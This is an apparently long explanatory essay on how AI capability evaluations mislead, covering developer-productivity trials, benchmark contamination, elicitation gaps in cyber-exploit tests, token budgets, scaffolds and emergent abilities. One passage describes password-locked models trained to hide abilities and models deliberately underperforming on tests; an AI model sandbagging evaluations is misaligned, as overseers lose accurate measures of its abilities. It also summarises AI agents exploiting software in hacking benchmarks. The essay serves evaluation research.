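METR's best-known evidence is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers recruited had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

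| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' prediction | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The best models of early 2025 could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so a reader of the leaderboard would have expected them to save time. But the measured effect was a slowdown, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers misjudged it too, and still thought AI had helped after they had finished.

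The trial measured how much the tools helped experts on large, familiar projects with high standards. Becker and colleagues say that the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere, and that better prompting or fine-tuning might have reversed it. A model may also be able to do a task and still slow down someone who already knows how. One participant reported in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

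That problem became much worse when METR repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. These are probably the tasks and people that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gains were larger.

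A survey avoids this problem but depends on people's impressions. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and judged that both were exaggerating.

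The survey answers are probably too high and the second trial's results too low, which leaves a wide range. The first trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

### Scores on tests the developer didn't choose

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported scores for its V4 model that were roughly level with those of leading US models. Evaluators at the US government's CAISI then tested V4 on a set of benchmarks they had fixed in advance. V4 was behind on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including a restricted-access set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and a non-public software engineering test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's overall conclusion.

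There are several possible explanations. Answers to the public tests may have leaked into V4's training data, or DeepSeek may have tuned the model for tests it knew. DeepSeek may also have published only the results on which V4 did well, which would mislead readers even if every score was accurate. CAISI's comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two sets of tests differ in subject as well as secrecy. A cleaner check for leaks would be to write new questions in the style of a public benchmark and see how far the same model's score falls. CAISI has an interest in how US models compare with Chinese ones, though once it had committed to its benchmarks, it could not change them to suit the results.

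The DeepSeek case counts against the idea that leaderboards hide breadth. DeepSeek's report covered many benchmarks, and someone who judged V4's general ability by them would have overestimated it.

### How both complaints can be true

The two complaints concern different errors. One is that a model's score on a task overstates or understates its real ability at that task. The other is that people draw wrong conclusions from that score about tasks nobody tested.

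The earlier ten-task example can show how the two problems combine. A specialist's real ability is 90 on the first task and 20 on the others, while a generalist's is 80 on all ten. Suppose only the first task has a public benchmark, and leaked answers add eight points to both models' scores on it.

| | Real ability on task 1 | Published score on task 1 | Tasks it can do, at a pass mark of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
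| Specialist | 90 | 98 | 1 |
| Generalist | 80 | 88 | 10 |

Both published scores are too high. A reader who takes a high score as a sign of general ability will overrate the specialist by up to nine tasks, while one who assumes each score reflects a single skill will underrate the generalist by nine, even though its score was inflated. Removing the leaked answers would correct the scores, but readers could still make either mistake.

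The ARC puzzles could have led people to overestimate the general ability of a tiny puzzle-solving model, which scored respectably, and to underestimate that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored very low.

Leaked answers, lucky ratings and broken tests are evidence about the first error, while Raji and colleagues' argument is about the second. METR's studies concern a further step, from what a model can do on a test to how much it helps people at work. That help also depends on the people and the standards they have to meet. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is unusually informative because they measured both a narrow score and a broader one on the same model.

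Inflated scores are better documented than cases where people underrate a model's breadth. But none of these studies measured how often people underrate a general model because its scores are unremarkable, so they don't show that this mistake is rare.

Evaluators should also consider whether an error raises or lowers scores. If leaked answers raised a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, a high score may overstate the danger, while the case for ruling out the ability based on a low score is stronger than it looks. Contamination is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. Faults that lower scores, such as rejecting correct answers or allowing only one attempt, are more worrying for a claim that a model lacks an ability.

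### Whether scores can exclude general ability

Raji and colleagues' argument is also a problem for people who think leaderboards hide general capability and hope a better leaderboard would reveal it. If no finite set of tests can establish generality, adding tasks won't be enough, because a model that passes a hundred tasks might still fail most of the others.

The same reasoning applies to failure. A system could fail every item on a finite benchmark and still do many other things well, so low scores can't prove that a model is narrow. An evaluator who accepts this argument can't confirm or rule out general ability from scores alone.

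Raji and colleagues' argument is about proof, but evaluators usually have to rely on evidence. A model's success could always, in principle, come from stored answers, but that explanation becomes unlikely once the model has succeeded at ten new and very different tasks that its developer could not have prepared for. How much those successes should raise an evaluator's expectations for an eleventh task depends on how strongly skills are correlated, which the argument can't establish.

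A claim that a model has one dangerous ability is easier to confirm than a claim that it is generally capable. If a model breaks into a realistic test network without help, it can break into at least that kind of network, whatever else it can do. A hundred failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because another method might have worked.

Harmful capabilities are harder to rule out in a general model, since it may be able to reach the same harmful result in many ways, including some that no tester has considered. Testing specific behaviours, as Raji and colleagues recommend, helps with the known ways. Ruling out the rest must depend partly on judgement about the model, however many times it has failed to produce the harmful result in tests.

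## Scores taken before anyone has found how to use the model

Teams that entered GLUE could prepare their systems however they liked, so the people who ran a system had usually spent months learning how to get good results from it. In tests of general-purpose models, the tester usually takes a finished model that someone else built and runs it under a fixed protocol, with the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing budget as every other model. This makes the comparison fair, but each score measures only how well the model performs when used in that one way.

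This hardly mattered for a specialist, because there was only one sensible way to use a program that classified film reviews. People can use a general model in countless ways, and the tester may have picked a bad one. If S(m,t,e) is the score of model m on task t when someone uses it in way e, and e₀ is the test protocol, the elicitation gap is

G(m,t) = max over e of S(m,t,e) − S(m,t,e₀)

Elicitation is the search for a better e. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods. They include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that run the model in a loop and let it act on what it finds. Nobody knows the true maximum score, since it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers use the best score anyone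 has obtained so far instead, so the true gap is at least as large as the one they report.

### Website code and "Let's think step by step"

*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report in which Dario Amodei, a former research head at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, describes how OpenAI learned what GPT-3 could do. During training, OpenAI unexpectedly found that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of its abilities, and he worried that someone could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

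This is an anecdote, without any information about how good the websites were. It also describes a more basic problem than a misleading score, because the published benchmarks for GPT-3 didn't test whether it could make websites.

Arithmetic is a clearer case, because people had tested it and got low scores. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) took a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released and added "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out some reasoning, which they gave back to it in a second prompt that asked for the final answer. The table compares four ways of prompting the same model on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

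| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The second row is the few-shot method that GPT-3 had made standard. A tester who followed it carefully would have reported that the model failed two-thirds of the MultiArith problems, when it could solve more than nine in ten. The extra sentence contained no arithmetic and took almost no effort to add. On GSM8K, adding it worked better than fine-tuning, which had brought an earlier version of GPT-3 to 33%.

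Some of the other gains are less impressive. One task is to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. Kojima and colleagues got 12.8% without the extra sentence, and raised this to 53.8% by changing only the phrase used to prompt for the final answer. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.8% probably reflects answers in the wrong form. The phrase made little difference on MultiArith, where the gain came from the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on common-sense questions.

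Repeated attempts can raise a score further. Google's PaLM model scored 12.5% on GSM8K when asked directly and 43.0% with the extra sentence. It reached 70.1% when researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. If the user can recognise a correct answer, even a rare success is enough. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

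1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, but its expected score on a test that allows only one attempt is 5%. Many cyberattacks need only one successful attempt.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) tested whether language models could exploit flaws in software. The Meta team wanted to track progress because a breakthrough could matter for security and policy. In one group of tests, a small program reserved a fixed amount of memory for its input, and input that was too long would spill over and change a neighbouring value. The model had to find an input that changed this value in the right way, and it got half marks if its input spilled over without doing so.

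Much of the design was sound. Bhatt and colleagues generated the programs at random so that no model could have memorised them, and they made sure that each had a solution. Most models did not fully solve the tests, and the best score on the buffer-overflow tests was 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that more research was needed before models could write exploits on their own, although they noted that models that were better at coding scored higher.

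Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, thought the test was unrealistically hard. They pointed out that the model was given the whole program and had to return a single answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. Human experts would form a guess, run the program, see what happened and try again. Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime that let a model do the same. In up to 16 steps per attempt, the model could browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger, and have the system check whether its attack had worked.

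| Model | Meta's format, 1 attempt | Meta's format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand also got very low scores when they repeated Meta's test, as the first column shows, so Meta had measured accurately. They then changed the setup without retraining anything, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt. Repetition alone explains little of this, since twenty attempts in Meta's format produced only 0.20, all of it from half marks. The original scores measured how well a model could name the right input without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Readers who concluded that models were bad at exploiting software also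 had to assume, wrongly, that the models had performed about as well as they could.

Google advertised an improvement of up to twentyfold, which compares Meta's published score of 0.05 with a score of 1.00 that took several attempts. With one attempt each, the improvement over Meta's score was about fourteenfold.

Naptime's improvement on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash, was smaller than it first looked. The best published score was 0.24 and Naptime reached 0.76. But a more reliable way of detecting crashes alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score in Meta's format, from 0.16 to 0.32. Glazunov and Brand also found that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in Meta's format and 0.55 with Naptime, with twenty attempts each.

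The weaker models gained much less on the memory-spill tests. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model must reach a certain level before it can handle so many tools. That is plausible, but their test setup also lowered the weaker models' scores. Their prompt, like Meta's, never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

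Meta's practical conclusion may still have been right at the time. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work, because real research involves finding where to look in a huge system. But that progress came quickly. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how, by November 2024, Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google built that system around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored between 0.01 and 0.02 in Meta's format.

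Other hacking tests show similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) note that GPT-4o's reported success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, was at most 40%. Their group, Palisade Research, raised it to 92% in five weeks.

### How large a budget a test allows

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and most tests stop it after a set number. Until recently, a low limit had little effect on the results of hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck early and waste their remaining tokens. This changed with the models of late 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that these models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than tests usually allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI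 raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Each further point therefore costs more than the last, but a run with the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost adds up for an evaluator who runs many tasks several times each, but an attacker with one target could easily pay for a single run.

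AISI's largest token budgets were for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

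A later analysis complicates this result. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how fast each model's score y was still rising at the limit T:

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They counted a model as having levelled off if its score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high but not perfect score, and Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off apparently because the task was too hard for it. The other three models were still improving at 100 million tokens. All ten models that AISI ran on its 71 shorter hacking tasks were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

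McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with budgets well above the usual ones.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
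| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, but a larger budget clearly doesn't help on every benchmark. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little because their usual limits were already generous, but HealthBench scores barely changed even with more than 600 times as many tokens. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

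The experiment on repeated submissions supports this. Models could answer the same question many times, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates the gain for someone who doesn't know the answer, because they couldn't tell which submission to keep. A hacker can see from the target's response whether an attempt worked, but someone following a model's advice on growing a virus might not find out for weeks whether it was right, so the 25.2-point gain is a poor guide to that kind of risk.

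A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a long attack scores zero, the same as an agent that did not know how to begin.

The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Anyone who had kept the lower limit so that scores stayed comparable from year to year would have underestimated both the newest models and the speed of progress.

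### Light fine-tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training. It reviews published improvements of many kinds, including prompts and tools, and estimates how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. For most improvements, this was more than five times the original compute, and for some it was more than twenty times. These are rough conversions from other people's results, and the models are now old.

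METR (2024) compared fine-tuning with other ways of improving a model's performance, using 195 tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple website. The original GPT-4, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of them in a simple scaffold. After OpenAI fine-tuned it to follow instructions and use tools, it completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the rate to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, so the increase from 5% to 30% may overstate the effect of fine-tuning.

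Most of the gap in that experiment had therefore closed before any outside tester saw the model. The remaining gap may be largest for abilities that developers don't train for, and METR warned that dangerous abilities might be among them.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, but it may be unreliable when no person can demonstrate the hidden ability. The same methods could help against a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, though a model that resisted them would be harder to catch than these locked models.

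### Whether the gap is shrinking

The gap caused by careless prompt wording has probably shrunk a lot. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so the models no longer need a prompt like Kojima's "Let's think step by step" to do it.

Better scaffolds also seem to matter little for software work. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher compared METR's simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed its result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, found that scaffolds running the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, although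 some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

These results may not apply beyond software, which developers train their models on heavily. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The results at the easier level roughly fit this prediction, with accuracy varying between scaffolds by 4 to 13 percentage points for three leading models and by 23 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. But at the harder level, accuracy varied most for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, with a gap of 28 points.

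The figure of 28 leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. One of the three scaffolds had different tools from the others. Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made scaffolds with a separate planning step look more useful than they normally are. The study is good evidence that the gap need not shrink as models improve, but weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

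Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed existing results for 18 models and found that changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others on GAIA, and substantially reordered the ranking on most benchmarks. A score taken with one scaffold can therefore mislead readers even about which model is better.

Small token budgets understate the abilities of newer models by more than they did for older ones, at least in hacking and up to the models of spring 2026, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For any one model, this gap has a limit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns, with performance eventually levelling off among the models of every release period it examined. An evaluator can raise the budget until performance levels off, but this may take more tokens than the previous model needed.

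A measured gap can also be small because the model already scores 95% and can't improve by more than five points, or because the testers may have compared two equally poor methods. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped once the software preserved its reasoning, which shows that scores taken with ordinary settings can still greatly understate what a model can do.

### Whose skill an elicited score measures

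Someone could object that Naptime's scores partly reflect the skill of two Google experts, Glazunov and Brand, who chose the tools, built the debugger interface and decided how many steps to allow. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo itself was bad at exploiting software.

One way to separate the model's contribution from the experts' is to keep the experts' work fixed and change the model. With the same tools, prompt and twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.21. The tools can't explain that difference, though some of it may come from the unclear prompt. The kind of help the experts gave also matters. A debugger shows what a program is doing but not how to attack it, and "Let's think step by step" is equally useful for every problem. With a hint about where the flaw lies, however, the person giving it would have done part of the task.

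Palisade's contests suggest that getting good results doesn't always take much skill. In March 2025, seven AI agents competed against human teams on 20 hacking challenges. An agent whose team had spent about 500 hours on its software solved 19, and so did Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt. Palisade's earlier agent solved 14. Petrov and Volkov had used that agent to set the difficulty, aiming for challenges that AI would solve about half the time. The higher scores showed that they had underestimated what other teams could do. Open competition with prizes gave those teams a reason to find better methods, much as GLUE had for its entrants.

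The elicitor's preparation mattered a great deal in a second contest a week later. The team that had put in 500 hours of work solved 20 of 62 challenges, and Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't set up its software to handle.

The objection is therefore right about comparisons. If one company's model gets five weeks of expert attention and another's gets an afternoon, the difference in scores is weak evidence about the models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing a model with the scaffold people will actually use when predicting its ordinary performance, and with the best of several scaffolds when estimating the most it can do.

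For a safety evaluator, a model's danger depends partly on the elicitor's skill. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims for a score that covers whatever plausible later improvements could make accessible, since people may fine-tune or modify a model after its release. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A score from an expert team describes what such a team could do with the model immediately. It may also describe what amateurs could do later, because software like Naptime takes experts to build but much less skill to copy.

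Elicitors can also fool themselves by adjusting prompts and tools until they suit one test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scaffolds designed for a benchmark may not work as well on other tasks. To address this, METR's guidelines have elicitors work on one set of tasks before the model is tested on another.

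## Scoring rules and ceilings that conceal steady gains

Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and report the percentage right. As a model steadily improves, its score can stay near 0% through several versions and then climb quickly. Once the score is close to 100%, further progress hardly changes it.

### Answers that need every step right

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

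| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Each row raises per-step accuracy by the same amount, but the share of correct answers grows by about one percentage point, then nine, then 49. Someone who saw only the last column would think that almost nothing had happened for a long time before a breakthrough.

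A small test makes this worse. On 100 such tasks, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times in ten, and the model in the second row about one time in four. A tester could easily record zero for both and miss the difference.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers train language models to reduce their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. In one example, GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the second-largest version got 8%, and the largest got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below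 30% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

Loss averages over everything a model might write, so it is easier to predict than performance on any one task, which is a tiny part of that whole. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. They warned that harmful abilities could also be absent from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones.

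Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. One was WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues had suspected GPT-3's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later did clearly better than guessing, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters.

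Wei and colleagues also noted that the scoring might partly explain the jumps in scores. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options, not get a series of steps right.

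### Whether the metric creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their model is the ten-step sum with loss added. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the model's size N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

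The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), and the probability of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is roughly

accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

For a long answer, this curve stays near zero and then rises steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L × [1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)], changes much more gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects apparent gains across four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked answers right or wrong, performance improved suddenly with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the same answers, it improved smoothly. They also wrote more test problems and found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, got some right, at a rate better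 than chance.

Over 92% of the jumps identified on BIG-Bench occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. Exact match gives credit only when the model's output matches the right answer exactly. Multiple-choice marking gives no credit until the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so it can produce a jump even on tasks without steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to the right option, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image models. These models improved gradually at copying pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a copy counted only if its error was below a cutoff.

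GPT-3's three-digit additions look less dramatic when read this way. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, a score of 8% means that the model got about 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% means about 93%. The last increase in size, about thirteenfold, then roughly doubled the accuracy per digit, while the published score rose tenfold. (The estimate is crude, since a mistake in carrying affects more than one digit.)

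Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that they had shown only some of the claimed ones to be mirages. Their explanation also accounts for past jumps in scores better than it predicts new ones. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump or when, and that in this sense the abilities "are still unpredictable".

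### When a jump in the score is a jump in danger

An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses this comparison to accept that metrics can make steady gains look sudden, but reject the conclusion that all sudden gains in capability are illusory. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they need several steps to go right in a row, and people may not know how to break them into predictable parts until a model has done them.

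Many kinds of harm are also all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a company's data usually gets no data. If accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 between two versions of a model, the chance of a complete attack rises from 11% to 60%. Partial credit would show an improvement from 8 steps to 9.5, which badly understates the change in danger. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the metric that matters most for policy may itself be discontinuous.

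An evaluator needs both the all-or-nothing score, which better estimates what the model can do today, and the step score, which gives better warning of what its successor might do. A developer who publishes only the all-or-nothing score can truthfully report that a model failed 99% of attempts, even if the next version is about to succeed at most of them.

The steepness of the rise depends on the assumption of independence, which real models don't satisfy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. Seeing its own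 earlier mistakes made a model more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. A model can also repair a mistake, and a human attacker can do a step the model can't. Either would make the rise in successful attacks start earlier and look less sudden.

### Predicting the jumps

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU scores began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. It reports the same pattern for the Brier score and for the probability the model gave to the right option.

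Luck in training may account for part of this. Each training run starts from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of a small Qwen model at random 80 times and retrained each copy on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required form, and the other did at least as well as guessing. Copies of a model three times the size consistently scored about as well as guessing or better. The split also appeared in the loss, so right-or-wrong marking didn't create it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's chance of learning a skill can rise gradually with size, even though any single model either learns it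 or doesn't.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of the Pythia models, a set of small open models with saved copies from throughout their training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Transplanting those attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump recovered most of the missing ability. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes in the model, though the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple.

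Snell and colleagues tried to predict jumps in performance. They fine-tuned models that scored no better than chance on a task and found that fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting did. With more training examples, it appeared in still weaker models. By varying the number of examples and extrapolating down to the handful in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, this method in some cases accurately predicted jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

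Evaluators could use the same method on a dangerous ability if they had enough examples of the task done well. However, a fourfold margin gives little warning, and the method assumes that the next model differs mainly in its original training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can shift performance substantially without any change in the computing power used for the original training. Forecasts of averages are more dependable. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work on BIG-Bench that could predict models' overall performance but not their performance on individual tasks. This limits the use of such forecasts for safety, since a rule-out claim usually concerns one particular ability.

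### How little an easy item tells

At the top of the scale, the trouble is that nearly every model passes nearly every item. If a model passes an item with probability p, the result has variance p(1 − p). One common way to measure ability is by the log-odds, a = ln[p/(1 − p)], which has no ceiling. A small increase in a raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so n items fix the model's ability with variance

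[p(1 − p)/n] ÷ [p(1 − p)]² = 1 / [n p(1 − p)]

Each item therefore contributes p(1 − p) units of information. That is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and 0.0099, about 25 times less, when it passes 99% of the time. Information falls even though the margin of error is about five times smaller at 99% than at 50%, because the same gain in ability moves the score 25 times less.

Suppose a new model scores 99% where the old one scored 98%. This halves the failure rate and roughly doubles the odds of success, but a tester would need more than 1,100 items to distinguish the two models with the usual 95% confidence. Doubling the odds from a starting score of 50% would raise the score to about 67%, and a tester could detect that change with about 64 items.

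Small gains near the top can matter a great deal for long tasks. With a constant accuracy per step of p, the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. The better model gains less than one point on a benchmark of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short-task benchmarks can therefore create an illusion of slowing progress. In their test, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while its nearest rival, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

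### How quickly benchmarks fill up

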